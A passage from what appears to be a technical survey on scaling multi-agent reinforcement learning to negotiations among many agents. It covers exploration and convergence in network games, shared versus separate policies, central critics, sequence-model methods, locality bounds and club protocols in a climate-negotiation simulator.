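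### How exploration can stabilise learning

Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Learning in Network Games with Many Players*, did both. They studied games in which each agent's payoff depends only on its neighbours in a network, and looked for an equilibrium in which agents sometimes choose inferior actions. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, agent i chooses action a with probability

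$$x_i(a) = \frac{e^{\,r_i(a)/\tau_i}}{\sum_b e^{\,r_i(b)/\tau_i}}$$

The *exploration rate* $\tau_i$ determines how random agent $i$'s choices are. As $\tau_i$ approaches zero, the agent almost always picks the best action, and the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium. When $\tau_i$ is very high, the agent chooses nearly at random. The ratio α/β has the same effect in the rule Sanders and colleagues used.

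Hussain and colleagues proved that a continuous-time version of Q-learning, a method in which agents learn the value of each action, converges to a single quantal response equilibrium from any starting point if every agent satisfies

$$\tau_i > \delta_i d_i$$

where $d_i$ is its number of neighbours. The *influence bound* $\delta_i$ is the most that one neighbour can change agent i's reward for any action by switching to a different action itself. More exploration helps because each agent then reacts less sharply to changes in the others' behaviour. The total number of agents doesn't appear in the condition.

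The table compares two networks of 27 agents, one in which every agent is connected to every other and a ring in which each agent has two neighbours. The figures are for an influence bound of 5 and an agent with two possible actions, one of which earns 10 more than the other.

| | All connected | Ring |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours per agent | 26 | 2 |
| Exploration rate must exceed | 130 | 10 |
| Chance of choosing the better action at that rate | 52% | 73% |
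| Average loss from not always choosing it | 4.8 | 2.7 |

An agent with 26 counterparts also has more at stake, so if an action earned 5 more from every neighbour, the agent would choose it 73% of the time in either network. The high exploration rate does the most harm when an action works well with some counterparts and badly with others, so that its overall advantage is small.

In simulations of 15 agents, Hussain and colleagues found that learning needed a lower exploration rate to settle in a ring than in a fully connected network. As the number of agents increased, the required rate rose linearly in the fully connected network but stayed the same in the ring.

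### What the guarantee costs

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so agents may settle with much less exploration. In one test game, a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the payoffs almost sum to zero, the condition requires an exploration rate above 28 for 15 fully connected agents. Hussain and colleagues give a second condition, based on how closely neighbours' interests coincide, under which a rate just over 0.35 is enough. If the payoffs between every pair of neighbours sum exactly to zero, any positive rate works.

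Too much exploration leaves agents playing poorly. Hussain and colleagues calculated how much any agent could gain by changing only its own policy:

$$\varepsilon = \max_i\; \tau_i\Bigl(\max_a \ln x_i(a) - \sum_a x_i(a)\ln x_i(a)\Bigr)$$

The part in brackets compares the logarithm of the probability of the agent's favourite action with the average logarithm over all its choices. It is zero if the agent chooses every action equally often, since at this equilibrium that happens only when all its actions earn the same. For nine actions it is at most about 1.04, so no agent can gain more than about 1.04 times the highest exploration rate. In the example with two actions, cutting the exploration rate from 10 to 1 reduces the average loss from 2.7 to less than 0.001, but a rate of 1 is well below the level that guarantees convergence.

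Hussain and colleagues suggest starting with enough exploration for the agents' learning to settle, then repeatedly lowering it for whichever agent could gain the most by changing its policy. They stop when learning no longer settles and keep the last stable result. The method brought agents closer to a Nash equilibrium in tests on 500 random games, each with 15 agents in a ring and two actions per agent. It requires a central controller to set each agent's exploration rate.

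### Random networks and separate offers

Leonte and colleagues extended the analysis from rings to random networks, in which each pair of agents has the same chance of being connected. They found that the exploration needed depends mainly on the expected number of neighbours per agent and, when that is held fixed, only weakly on the total number of agents. The proof assumes that every connected pair plays the same two-player game, but simulations with different games for different pairs showed the same trend.

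In one set of simulations, when each pair of agents had a 5% chance of being connected, learning settled at exploration rates below 2 even with more than 150 agents (about seven neighbours each). When the chance was 75%, learning could fail to settle with as few as 25 agents (about 18 neighbours each). If the chance of connection is fixed, the number of neighbours still grows with the number of agents, so a negotiation format stays sparse only if it limits how many counterparts each agent has.

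In the network games, each agent chooses one action and uses it with all its neighbours, but a negotiator in all-pairs negotiation can make a different offer to each counterpart. If no deal affects any other, the 27 agents are playing 351 separate two-player games. A separate learner for each offer would have one neighbour instead of 26, so with an influence bound of 5, the exploration rate would only have to exceed 5 instead of 130. A tight budget connects these games again. Stability depends on how many other decisions affect each choice, and how strongly.

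### From matrix games to negotiating networks

The convergence results above come from games in which agents make one choice, receive a payoff and start again. Negotiation has rounds, so an offer can affect later rounds, even for agents that never deal with the one who made it. Hussain et al. and Leonte et al. leave games with changing states to future work.

The equations also simplify learning by updating the value of every action in each round, whereas ordinary Q-learning updates only the action the agent took. In ordinary Q-learning, the values of rarely chosen actions can therefore stay out of date for a long time. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, showed that this makes a big difference even with two agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each agent does better by defecting but both do better if they both cooperate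 than if they both defect. Under some settings, the agents cooperated long enough to appear settled, but the cooperation was temporary.

Goll and colleagues also found that giving more weight to future rewards could make the agents' policies oscillate permanently. The simplified equations cannot show this because the discount factor, which sets that weight, drops out of them. This matters for negotiation because agents that bargain over many rounds must give weight to later rewards.

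The simplified equations do describe agents that collect a large batch of experience before each update. Goll and colleagues cite earlier work that found good agreement with batches of about 1,000 to 10,000 interactions. PPO also collects a batch before updating, so it may be closer to the equations than ordinary Q-learning is. But neural networks complicate this, because one update can change a network's behaviour in many situations at once, including some that were not in the batch.

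Because of these differences, the numerical thresholds, such as 8.4 for α/β or 130 for the exploration rate, don't carry over to neural negotiators, including those trained with PPO. The results also don't show that 27 such negotiators will fail to settle. Foerster and colleagues note that separate Q-learners often work well in practice despite having no guarantee of convergence.

The stabilising effect of exploration is more likely to carry over. Hussain and colleagues point out that a quantal response equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium of a modified game, in which each agent receives a bonus for keeping its choices random. PPO often includes a similar *entropy bonus*, which a trainer can raise when policies keep cycling, then lower gradually. Because the bonus can make policies look stable by keeping them close to random, rewards measured without it better indicate whether the agents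 have learned to negotiate.

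## Choosing what the agents share during training

Anyone training the 27 negotiators has to decide how many networks to build and what information each one receives. Each agent can have its own policy, all the agents can share one, or a single network can choose every agent's action in sequence. This choice affects how much memory the run needs, how much experience each network learns from and how steadily it learns. It also depends on whether the agents have the same interests, because several methods that scale well work only if all the agents receive the same reward.

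### Separate policies

Each region in RICE-N observes the latest proposals it has sent and received, according to *AI for Global Climate Cooperation*. With 26 of each and two numbers per proposal, a region's policy network needs 104 inputs for proposals. It also needs 234 outputs for offers, as calculated earlier. With two hidden layers of 64 units, one such network has about 25,700 weights, so 27 separate networks have about 695,000. Each network's inputs and outputs grow in proportion to the number of agents, n, and there are n networks, so the total grows as n². Even with 189 agents, the total is only about 30 million weights, which fit easily on one graphics card.

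The larger problem is that each network learns only from its own agent's offers, so all 27 have to discover separately that, for example, sellers refuse prices below their costs. *Phantom* (2022), which presents a framework for simulating markets, tested policy sharing with 60 learning advertisers in three families of 20. When the advertisers shared policies, training converged in about 8 minutes instead of 22 and used about 3.5 times less memory.

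In return, separate policies let agents differ in any way, including in their rewards and possible actions, and let identical agents take different roles. In the four-country climate game of Moll-Elsborg and colleagues, countries' shares of the total effort ranged from 13% to 46% without penalties for broken deals. A single policy that could not tell the countries apart would have hidden this free-riding.

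Updating separate policies all at once can leave every agent worse off, even if each update would be an improvement on its own. Kuba, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which two agents each choose a number and both receive the product as their reward. The first agent's choices average −0.25 and the second's average 0.25, so the expected reward is about −0.06. Given the other's current average, the first agent should raise its number and the second should lower its own. If both move by 1, the averages become 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward falls to about −0.56. If the first agent moves to 0.75 before the second responds, the second moves up to 1.25 instead, and the expected reward rises to about 0.94.

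HAPPO, a version of PPO that Kuba and colleagues built on this idea, updates the agents in turn. The theory behind it guarantees steady improvement only for teams with a common reward. Among rivals, an agent that updates late may raise its own reward by lowering the rewards of those that updated before it. The 27 updates also have to run one after another.

Agents may also need to learn at different speeds. *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation* (2025) describes a chain of agents in which each can earn a reward only if all those before it have acted correctly. Early agents learned quickly while later ones learned little, and giving all of them the same limit on policy changes slowed the whole team. The paper instead divides one overall limit unequally among the agents.

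### One policy for everyone

With *parameter sharing*, as in RICE-N, all 27 agents use one network. An identity input tells the network which agent it is acting for, usually as 27 numbers of which one is 1 and the rest are 0. Sharing reduces the total from 695,000 weights to about 27,500, and every update uses experience from all 27 agents.

Sharing weights does not turn the agents into a team. Vadori, Ganesh and colleagues (2020), in *Calibration of Shared Equilibria in General Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*, showed what happens when each agent keeps its own reward. Let $V_i(\pi_1, \pi_2)$ be agent i's expected return if it uses policy $\pi_1$ while all the others use $\pi_2$. The shared weights θ then move in the direction of

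$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_1} V_i(\pi_{\theta_1}, \pi_{\theta})\Big|_{\theta_1 = \theta}$$

When all 27 agents share one policy, each training update moves it in the direction that would most help a randomly chosen agent if the other 26 kept the current policy. In the bargaining version of Chicken, two agents that share a policy and have no identity input therefore drift towards the equilibrium in which both randomise between conceding and holding out, instead of learning for one to concede to the other.

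Vadori and colleagues call the end point a *shared equilibrium*. They proved that training reaches an approximate one if success in the game depends on something like a single skill, so that any policy change that increases an agent's reward also raises that skill. Rock-paper-scissors has no such skill, and negotiation may not either, since a policy that does well against soft negotiators may do badly against firm ones. The proof also assumes that an agent's counterparts are interchangeable apart from their types, which is wrong if, for example, only one of them sells red chips.

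Sharing could make training more or less stable. Each update is less noisy because it uses more data, but it changes all the agents at once. If an agent's 26 counterparts all become slightly firmer, the combined effect on that agent is 26 times that of one such change. If they changed independently and in random directions, the combined effect would typically be about five times that of one.

### When one network has to play different roles

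A strong negotiator with many alternatives may need to refuse an offer that a weak one should accept. If the two agents share weights and observe similar numbers, the strong agent's experience pushes those weights towards refusing, while the weak agent's pushes them towards accepting.

Kuba and colleagues used a game for an even number of agents, $n$, to show how badly a shared policy can perform. Every agent earns a reward of 1 if the first half choose 0 and the second half choose 1, or the reverse, and nothing otherwise. Separate policies can earn the reward every time. Under a shared policy, every agent chooses 1 with the same probability, so they succeed with probability at most $2/2^n$. For 26 agents, that is about once in 34 million attempts. Adding each agent's identity as an input removes this limit, because the network can then choose 0 for the first 13 agents and 1 for the rest.

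In practice the network may not learn to use the input. *HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) compared the three designs in one game that rewards agents for choosing different actions and another that rewards them for choosing the same one. The agents could see everyone's previous actions. The table gives average rewards over ten runs.

| | Different actions, 2 agents | Different actions, 16 agents | Same action, 2 agents | Same action, 16 agents |
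|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate policies | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.07 |
| Shared policy | 0.50 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shared policy with identity input | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

With 16 agents, adding the identity input recovered little of what sharing had lost in the first game and made results worse in the second. Tessera and colleagues found that different agents' gradients partly opposed one another. When they removed the observations and left only the identity input, the conflict almost disappeared and scores in the first game improved. The problem therefore came from feeding observations and identity into the same layers. The networks were very small and trained only briefly, so results could be better in a larger run. But negotiators face both kinds of task, since buyers do better if they spread out over the sellers, while all negotiators have to learn the same rules of exchange.

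Differences in the scale of agents' profits cause a simpler problem. The update averages over agents, so a negotiator with profits in the thousands will affect it far more than one with profits in the tens. Rescaling each agent's advantages separately before averaging fixes this without changing which offers are better for each agent.

When agents have conflicting roles, the easiest remedy is to train one policy per type of agent. In a supply chain with three layers of nine factories, three networks would each learn from nine agents. Vadori and colleagues describe an agent's type by numbers, such as its aversion to risk, which they redraw each episode and give to the network as inputs. This suits negotiators that differ mainly in their budgets or their costs of delay. If the types aren't known in advance, the method in *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) periodically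 measures how much the agents differ during training and regroups them accordingly.

Another remedy keeps a common core but gives each agent some weights of its own. In HyperMARL, a second network, called a hypernetwork, takes an agent's identity as input and generates the weights of that agent's policy. Tessera and colleagues tested this in 22 scenarios with up to 30 agents. It performed about as well as six established methods, and the agents' behaviour was as varied as with separate policies. The agents share experience, but the method doesn't necessarily save memory. To generate the small negotiating policy above, a hypernetwork whose last hidden layer has 64 units would need about 1.6 million weights, which is more than the total for 27 separate policies.

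*Prism* (Kim, Oh and Kim, 2026) uses far fewer extra weights. It splits each layer's weights into a set of directions that all agents share and a strength for each direction that every agent adjusts for itself. For the small negotiating policy, this would add at most 192 numbers per agent. Both methods did well on cooperative benchmarks, but it is still an open question how they perform when one agent's gain is another's loss.

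### A critic that sees everyone

MAPPO combines PPO with a central critic, the idea behind MADDPG. In the version Kuba and colleagues describe, every agent's update uses the same advantage, which assumes that all agents share the same reward. A high price is good for the seller and bad for the buyer, so negotiating agents need either one critic each or a shared critic with a separate output for each agent.

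A central critic removes part of the non-stationarity. In the earlier example, the seller's update cut its chance of accepting 70 from 80% to 50%. A critic that receives only the buyer's offer must lower its estimate for 70 from 24 to 15. A critic that also receives the seller's answer can keep its estimates, because the buyer still earns 30 if the seller accepts 70 and nothing if the seller refuses. But the buyer's policy still has to change, since the buyer must name a price before the seller answers. In a longer negotiation, the central critic's estimates also go out of date, because future profit depends on how all the agents will behave in later rounds.

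The computation required depends on the critic's inputs. If each agent's observation and action together take d numbers, a central critic has nd inputs, and n such critics have n²d in total. In all-pairs negotiation, d grows with n because each observation lists offers to and from n − 1 counterparts. If each offer is listed only once, as two numbers, a central critic has 2n(n − 1) inputs. The number of inputs therefore grows as n² for one critic and n³ for n critics. The table counts only the weights between the inputs and a first layer of 64 units.

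| | n = 4 | n = 27 | n = 189 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs per critic, with 20 numbers per agent | 80 | 540 | 3,780 |
| Inputs per critic, with all offers | 24 | 1,404 | 71,064 |
| Weights in n critics, with 20 numbers per agent | 20,480 | 933,120 | 46 million |
| Weights in n critics, with all offers | 6,144 | 2.4 million | 860 million |

The critics are small with 27 agents, but with 189 they take up about 3.4 gigabytes at four bytes per weight. Adam, a common training algorithm, stores two more numbers for every weight, bringing the total to over 10 gigabytes. A single critic with 189 outputs needs only 4.5 million weights in its first layer, but it still has to learn from noisy rewards which of 71,064 inputs matter to which agent. Restricting each critic's inputs to an agent's near neighbours is one way to make this easier.

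If the offers are public, as in the four-country climate game, a central critic adds little computation, because the input to each agent's own critic already grows with the square of the number of agents.

### Splitting a team's value

*Value decomposition* starts from a team's reward and learns a separate value function for each agent. In value decomposition networks (VDN), the team's value is the sum of the agents' values:

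$$Q_{\text{team}}(s, a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_i(o_i, a_i)$$

QMIX replaces VDN's sum with a learned function that never falls when one agent's value rises. With either method, if each agent picks the action with its highest $Q_i$, the resulting joint action has the highest team value, so there is no need to search through the joint actions. The agents can also share one network for their $Q_i$, so with fixed-size observations VDN needs hardly any extra weights as n grows.

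This doesn't work for self-interested bargaining. As with a central learner that maximises total profit, neither agent would learn to seek a better price for itself, because the price doesn't change the total. Training each $Q_i$ on agent i's own profit would make the price matter, but then there would be no common value to split, and the method would become ordinary separate Q-learning. There would also no longer be a joint action that is best for both agents.

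A single negotiator could again treat its own 26 offers as a team. But VDN and QMIX would have trouble with the buyer who needs one unit worth 100 and has two offers at 60. Accepting the second offer gains 40 if the buyer rejected the first, but loses 60 if the buyer accepted the first. QMIX can't represent this exactly, because it requires the better choice for one offer to stay the same whatever the buyer does with the other. Geng and colleagues note that a later method, QTRAN, removes such restrictions.

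### Treating the agents as a list

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is a Sequence Modeling Problem* (2022) introduced the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT), which processes agents much as a language model processes words. It reads all n observations, then chooses actions one at a time, so each agent's action can depend on those already chosen. In the Climbing game, the second agent would receive the first agent's choice, so it could match action 1 without risking the penalty of 30. MAT uses the same weights for every agent, so the number of weights need not grow with n. But the number of comparisons it makes between agents grows as n², from 729 for 27 agents to about a million for 1,024.

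*Sable* (Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2024) replaced these comparisons with a fixed-size summary. The network updates the summary as it moves down the list and gradually fades out older information, so its memory use grows only in proportion to n. Multi-Agent Mamba, from *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Selective State-Space Models* (2024), also scales linearly and performed about as well as MAT.

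Sable did best on 34 of 45 cooperative tasks. In one of them, a simulated battle with 27 learning agents, Sable scored 1.99, QMIX scored 1.42, and three other methods scored between 1.73 and 1.83. The highest score on any of the battle tasks was 2.00. Sable's lead over MAT on smaller tasks came from its memory of earlier steps, since without it Sable did only about as well as MAT.

Mahjoub and colleagues tested larger populations on a foraging task with 32, 64 and 128 agents and on a new task, Neom, with 32, 512 and 1,024. In Neom, the agents have to form a repeating pattern, and all receive a reward based on how far the whole team is from it. Training lasted 20 million steps. With 1,024 agents, Sable's score stayed at about 25, meaning that roughly 40% to 50% of the agents had reached the right position. MAT ran out of memory on a graphics card with 80 gigabytes. Agents that learned separately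 with PPO did well at first, but their scores then declined.

That decline is weaker evidence against separate learning than it seems, because Mahjoub and colleagues didn't tune each method on the large tasks, which would have taken too long. They reused settings from foraging with three agents and Neom with 16. A PPO clipping range that suits 16 agents, for example, may be much too wide for 1,024.

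*Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still describes Sable as state of the art. But both MAT and Sable assume that all agents share one reward, and one network needs every agent's observations whenever the agents act. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* also points out that agents early in the list influence those that come later. Among rivals, the last of the 27 negotiators would know what the other 26 were about to offer before it made its own offers.

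A more promising use is to choose one negotiator's offers to its 26 counterparts one at a time. Those offers share a reward, the negotiator's own profit. But MAT and Sable were tested only on teams, so this use is untried.

The next table shows how the number of weights grows under each option.

| | Growth with fixed-size observations and actions | Growth in all-pairs negotiation | Needs a common reward |
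|---|---|---|---|
| Separate policies | n | n² | No |
| One shared policy | Almost none | n | No |
| One policy per type | Number of types | n × number of types | No |
| One central critic per agent | n² | n³ | No |
| One central critic with one output | n | n² | Yes |
| VDN with a shared network | Almost none | n | Yes |
| MAT or Sable, with agents as the list | Almost none | n | Yes |

### Two policies for 1,000 agents

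Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus*, report training a much larger population with very little computation. Their agents control buildings with batteries and solar panels. Each building tries to minimise its own electricity bill, but the buildings' total grid use must stay below a limit on average.

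The method turns the limit into a price. Each building pays a charge λ for every unit it takes from the grid, on top of the market price, and λ is one of the inputs to its policy. During training λ takes many different values, so the policy learns how to respond to each. Afterwards the weights stay fixed, and every building adjusts its own copy of λ as it goes along:

$$\lambda_i \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda_i + \alpha\,(u_i - c/n)\bigr)$$

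where $u_i$ is the building's current grid use, c is the limit for all buildings together and α is a small step size. A building that uses more than its equal share raises its λ. It then moves its λ towards the average of its neighbours' values, and repeating this brings all the buildings close to the same charge.

Amaya-Corredor and colleagues trained one policy for ordinary buildings and one for buildings with double the demand, with a million PPO steps each. Training both took 26.7 minutes on a 16-core processor. They then ran copies of the two policies in populations of 10, 100, 500 and 1,000 buildings. Running time grew linearly with the number of buildings, but training time stayed the same because the copies needed no further training.

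The more detailed tests used seven buildings. The method stayed within the limit in all ten runs and cost only about 0.09% more than a central controller with access to every building's usage. When the buildings stopped exchanging their λ values, they met the limit only by postponing demand indefinitely. The policies also needed the charge as an input. Of 414 policies trained with fixed charges instead, only seven worked.

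This is strong evidence for a method of coordination, but not for training 1,000 agents together. Each policy learned alone, in a simulator with no other learning agents. That was possible because the buildings have *separable dynamics*, which means that no agent's action affects another agent's state. A building's next state depends only on its own current state and action, so the probability of any combination of next states is the buildings' separate probabilities multiplied together.

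Each building's reward also depends only on its own state and action, so the other agents don't affect its learning problem or make it non-stationary. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues write that methods with central critics are limited to a few dozen agents, but those methods can handle problems in which agents do affect one another's states.

Bargaining is one of those problems, because whether a buyer gets its goods depends on the seller's answer, and a deal changes the money and stock of both. The buildings also take λ as given, while negotiators must settle the price between them. The method relies on every building following the update rule, and a selfish building could keep its λ low and leave its neighbours to cut back.

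The idea may still help within one negotiator whose 26 deals affect one another only through a budget. The negotiator could train a single haggling policy that takes as an input how much it values each remaining dollar, use that policy with all 26 counterparts, and raise that value whenever it was spending too fast. Since the method enforces limits only on average, the negotiator would also need a rule that blocks offers it can't afford. Its counterparts would still be learning, so the policy would need retraining as they changed.

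## Limiting who negotiates with whom

When every agent negotiates with every other, 27 agents make 702 offers per round. If each agent negotiates with only four others, they make 27 × 4 = 108 offers. They could also form three groups of nine, in which all members negotiate with each other and one representative negotiates with the representatives of the other two groups. That takes 3 × 72 + 6 = 222 offers. In both formats, each agent still negotiates with individual counterparts who make their own offers, but it has fewer counterparts.

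| Offers per round | n = 27 | n = 189 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 702 | 35,532 |
| Four counterparts each | 108 | 756 |
| Groups of nine, one representative each | 222 | 1,932 |
| Groups of three, one representative each | 126 | 4,284 |

If each agent negotiates with a fixed number of counterparts, the number of offers grows in proportion to the number of agents. If agents are split into groups whose representatives negotiate with one another, the number of offers depends on group size. For 27 agents, groups of three require fewer offers than groups of nine, but 189 agents in groups of three would need 63 representatives, who would make 3,906 offers to one another.

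The reduction in each agent's choices is even larger. With four counterparts and nine possible offers to each, an agent has 9⁴ = 6,561 bundles to choose from instead of 6.5 × 10²⁴. In the network games described earlier, the exploration rate that guarantees convergence would also fall from 130 to 20. Groups of nine help less, since an ordinary member still has about 43 million bundles and a representative, with ten counterparts, has 3.5 billion.

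### Critics that see only nearby agents

A trainer can also limit the critics' inputs without changing the negotiation itself. *Scalable Neighborhood-Based Multi-Agent Actor-Critic* (Jensen and Goppelsroeder, 2026) does this with MADDPG-K, a version of MADDPG. At each step, MADDPG-K measures the distance between every pair of agents and stores a list of each agent's k nearest neighbours. During training, an agent's critic receives the observations and actions of that agent and its k neighbours, sorted by distance. With 20 numbers per agent and k = 4, each critic has 100 inputs regardless of the number of agents. A full critic, which receives data from every agent, would have 540 inputs with 27 agents and 3,780 with 189.

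Suppose each agent contributes d numbers, the first layer has h units and each update uses a batch of b records. The first-layer computation for all n critics then falls from about n²dhb to nkdhb. Finding the neighbours still takes n(n − 1)/2 distance calculations per step, or 351 for 27 agents, so total computation still grows as n². But each distance takes only a few arithmetic operations, while the n² term in MADDPG comes from large matrix multiplications. When Jensen and Goppelsroeder timed both methods with identical networks, MADDPG-K's advantage widened beyond 45 agents.

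Jensen and Goppelsroeder used far fewer agents to test learning. In a task where agents spread out to cover landmarks, they compared the methods with three to nine agents and k = 2. MADDPG-K did as well or better at every size. Its lead was largest with five agents and then shrank, and they expect the full critic to do better once there are enough agents, because two neighbours would give the critic too little information. They found no significant difference in a task where agents hide a target from an adversary, and no gain over their own version of MADDPG in a chase with four agents.

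The saving would be smaller if every agent negotiated with every other, because each agent's observation grows with n, so even the input of a critic that sees only five agents would grow with n.

### When distant agents can be ignored

Ignoring distant agents is safe only if they have little effect. Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, proved that their effect fades with distance in a network where each agent's next state depends only on its own action and on the current states of itself and its neighbours. Each agent's reward and policy depend only on its own state and action, although the result extends to neighbours' actions too. Suppose two situations differ only in the states and actions of agents more than κ links away from agent i. Then

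$$|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s',a')| \le \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^{\kappa+1}$$

where $\bar r$ is the largest possible reward per step and γ is the discount factor. The reason is that influence travels one link per step, so by the time it arrives, discounting has reduced its importance.

The guarantee is weak for patient agents. The fraction $\bar r/(1-\gamma)$ is the most an agent could earn. With a discount factor of 0.95 and κ = 3, the bound is 81% of that maximum, and reducing it to 5% would require counting agents up to 58 links away. That would include every agent in a ring of 27, where no two are more than 13 links apart. In all-pairs negotiation, all agents are neighbours, so none can be left out at any κ above zero.

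Influence fades faster if the effect of the starting state also shrinks over time. If that effect halves at every step, γ in the power becomes 0.475, and $0.475^4$ is about 5%. A market whose goods perish overnight might come close to this, but one with long contracts would not.

*Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* (2020) covers the case without discounting, where influence fades if each pair of agents interacts weakly enough and each agent has few enough neighbours. Chakraborty, Rege and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Locality in Scalable MARL*, relaxed this condition by also measuring how strongly policies react. In their example, agent 2's next state copies agent 1's action. If a change in agent 1's state shifts its action probabilities by at most 10 percentage points, it shifts the probabilities of agent 2's next state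 by at most 10 points too, even though copying looks like the strongest possible link. Randomness in the policies therefore helps keep influence local, as well as helping learning settle.

Reactive policies have the opposite effect and can link agents that never meet. If agent 9 changes its offers to agent 14 whenever agent 5 runs short of stock, agent 5 affects agent 14 without negotiating with it.

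Most of this theory is about teams. The method of Qu and colleagues maximises the average reward of all agents, so each agent updates its policy using its neighbours' critics as well as its own. *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that policies using information from at most κ links away can perform nearly as well as centralised ones, again for a common goal. In *Scalable Policy Optimization for Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Continuous State-Action Spaces* (2026), Wang, Dai and colleagues extend the approach to continuous actions, such as exact prices, but they also assume a team and known local rules.

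*Convergence Rates for Localized Actor-Critic in Networked Markov Potential Games* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives a guarantee for self-interested agents that does not depend on the number of agents. It bounds how much agents could gain, on average over training, by changing strategy on their own, apart from errors caused by ignoring distant agents and approximating values. The paper's example is commuters who choose roads and slow one another down. The guarantee requires a potential function for each neighbourhood, and each agent's next state must not depend on any other agent's current action. Bargaining, as noted earlier, doesn't meet the second condition.

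### What "nearest" means without a map

Jensen and Goppelsroeder's agents have positions on a plane, but negotiators usually don't. The two authors suggest learning a space in which distance reflects relevance, but leave this to future work. According to *Do LLM-derived graph priors improve multi-agent coordination?* (2026), nearly all existing methods specify the links by hand, derive them from a simple rule such as proximity, or learn them entirely from experience.

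Similarity is a poor rule for choosing counterparts. Two sellers of red chips are similar but have nothing to sell each other, so each should negotiate with buyers of red chips. However, a seller's critic may need information about the other seller, whose prices determine what those buyers will pay. The best neighbours for a critic can therefore differ from the best negotiating partners.

Agents can also choose partners based on past deals. In *Automated Peer-to-peer Negotiation for Energy Contract Settlements in Residential Cooperatives* (2019), an energy trader usually picks the peer with whom it has reached the fairest agreements, and occasionally picks one at random to discover better partners. But choosing partners also changes how agents behave. *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) lets agents choose whom to play in repeated rounds of a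 dilemma. Defecting brings an immediate gain but may lead others to avoid the defector. Each agent sees the recent actions of all n − 1 others when it chooses, so the choice still gets harder as n grows. The method also doesn't limit how many agents may choose the same partner. If all 26 others chose one popular seller, that seller would still have 26 negotiations to handle.

Learning whom to approach can be difficult even with ten players. In *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data*, players make binding commitments in a series of bilateral deals and receive rewards only at the end. A PPO policy that chose both partners and offers lowered the players' total by 46 points compared with not negotiating (standard error 26). A simple rule that judged each deal by its immediate payoff raised the total by 7.6 points (standard error 5.7). Late rewards also make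 the offers hard to learn, so partner choice may not be the main cause of the PPO policy's loss.

Learned links have worked better in large teams. In *Heterogeneous Information-Bottleneck Coordination Graphs for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Duan, Xuan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to decide which teammates exchange information. The method penalises links between groups more than links within them. In simulated battles with 36, 64 and 100 agents, it kept 13–14% of the possible links. With 100 agents, five of six runs converged, compared with three of six for QMIX, which uses no links.

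That percentage stayed the same as the teams grew, so the number of links per agent rose from about five to about 13. The network also has to score every pair before it can drop any, which means scoring 10,000 candidate links for 100 agents. Choosing the wrong groups makes the method perform worse. In a StarCraft battle with three types of unit, it won 81% of the time, but only 51% when Duan and colleagues reversed the penalties to favour links between groups, and 54% when the penalties were equal. The agents all shared one reward, so these tests don't show whether rival negotiators would learn useful links.

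### Clubs built around a common commitment

Renting and colleagues designed a club protocol for RICE-N, called Basic Club, in *AI4GCC-Team -- Below Sea Level* (2023). Every five years it works as follows:

1. Each region proposes a mitigation level.
2. Each region accepts or rejects the proposed levels and commits to the highest one it accepted. Regions committed to the same level form a club.
3. Club members charge a minimum tariff on goods from regions with lower levels. A club at level 9 charges a region at level 7 at least 3.
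4. They also cap the tariff on regions at their own level or higher. A club at level 6 charges a region at level 8 at most 2.

If each region makes one public proposal, a round has 27 proposals instead of 702. The regions still make 702 decisions to accept or reject, because each judges the other 26 proposals.

Warming was 2.09 °C with Basic Club and 4.43 °C without negotiation. As with the bilateral protocol, the rules could produce much of this reduction without any learning. An untrained region making the same random choices as in the earlier calculation has about a 74% chance of accepting at least one proposal at the top level. In a variant that let regions break their commitments, warming was 3.20 °C, so nearly half of the improvement disappeared. The tariffs may have contributed little, because they did not hurt the exporter in that version of RICE-N.

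Clubs can also share the burden unevenly. Over 40 runs of the variant with defection, regions with less capital tended to pay more for emission cuts, though the correlation was weak (−0.26). Carbon-intensive regions also tended to pay more, and that correlation was much stronger (0.94). Renting and colleagues warn that the protocol could harm the poorest countries unless tariff revenue goes back to them. They did not test whether clubs would survive the departure of a major member.

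Another RICE-N proposal, *Explore the possibility of advancing climate negotiations* (2023), bases its initial clubs on regional trade organisations and gradually reduces tariffs between members to zero. This avoids having to learn the initial groups, but carries existing alliances into the simulation.

### Groups that vote

Qin, Zhang and Pang (2023), in *Dynamic Grouping for Climate Change Negotiation*, divided the 27 regions into nine groups of three. They gave each group a region with enough capital and one with a large population, so that no group would start out weak. Each round has four steps:

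1. The members of each group settle how to divide the group's emission cuts among themselves.
2. Each group sends the other eight a required mitigation rate and a required savings rate.
3. Every region votes on the demands its group has received. If at least two of the three members accept a demand, it binds the group. Members must accept or reject both rates together.
4. A region that has disagreed with its partners more than 18 times enters a pool, where it can swap places with a region of similar population and capital.

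The groups exchange 72 proposals instead of 702, and the regions cast 216 votes.

| Protocol | Warming (°C) | Gross output |
|---|---|---|
| No negotiation | 4.47 | 6,608 |
| Bilateral | 1.93 | 4,333 |
| Fixed groups, mitigation only | 3.89 | 5,922 |
| Fixed groups, mitigation and savings | 3.41 | 7,569 |
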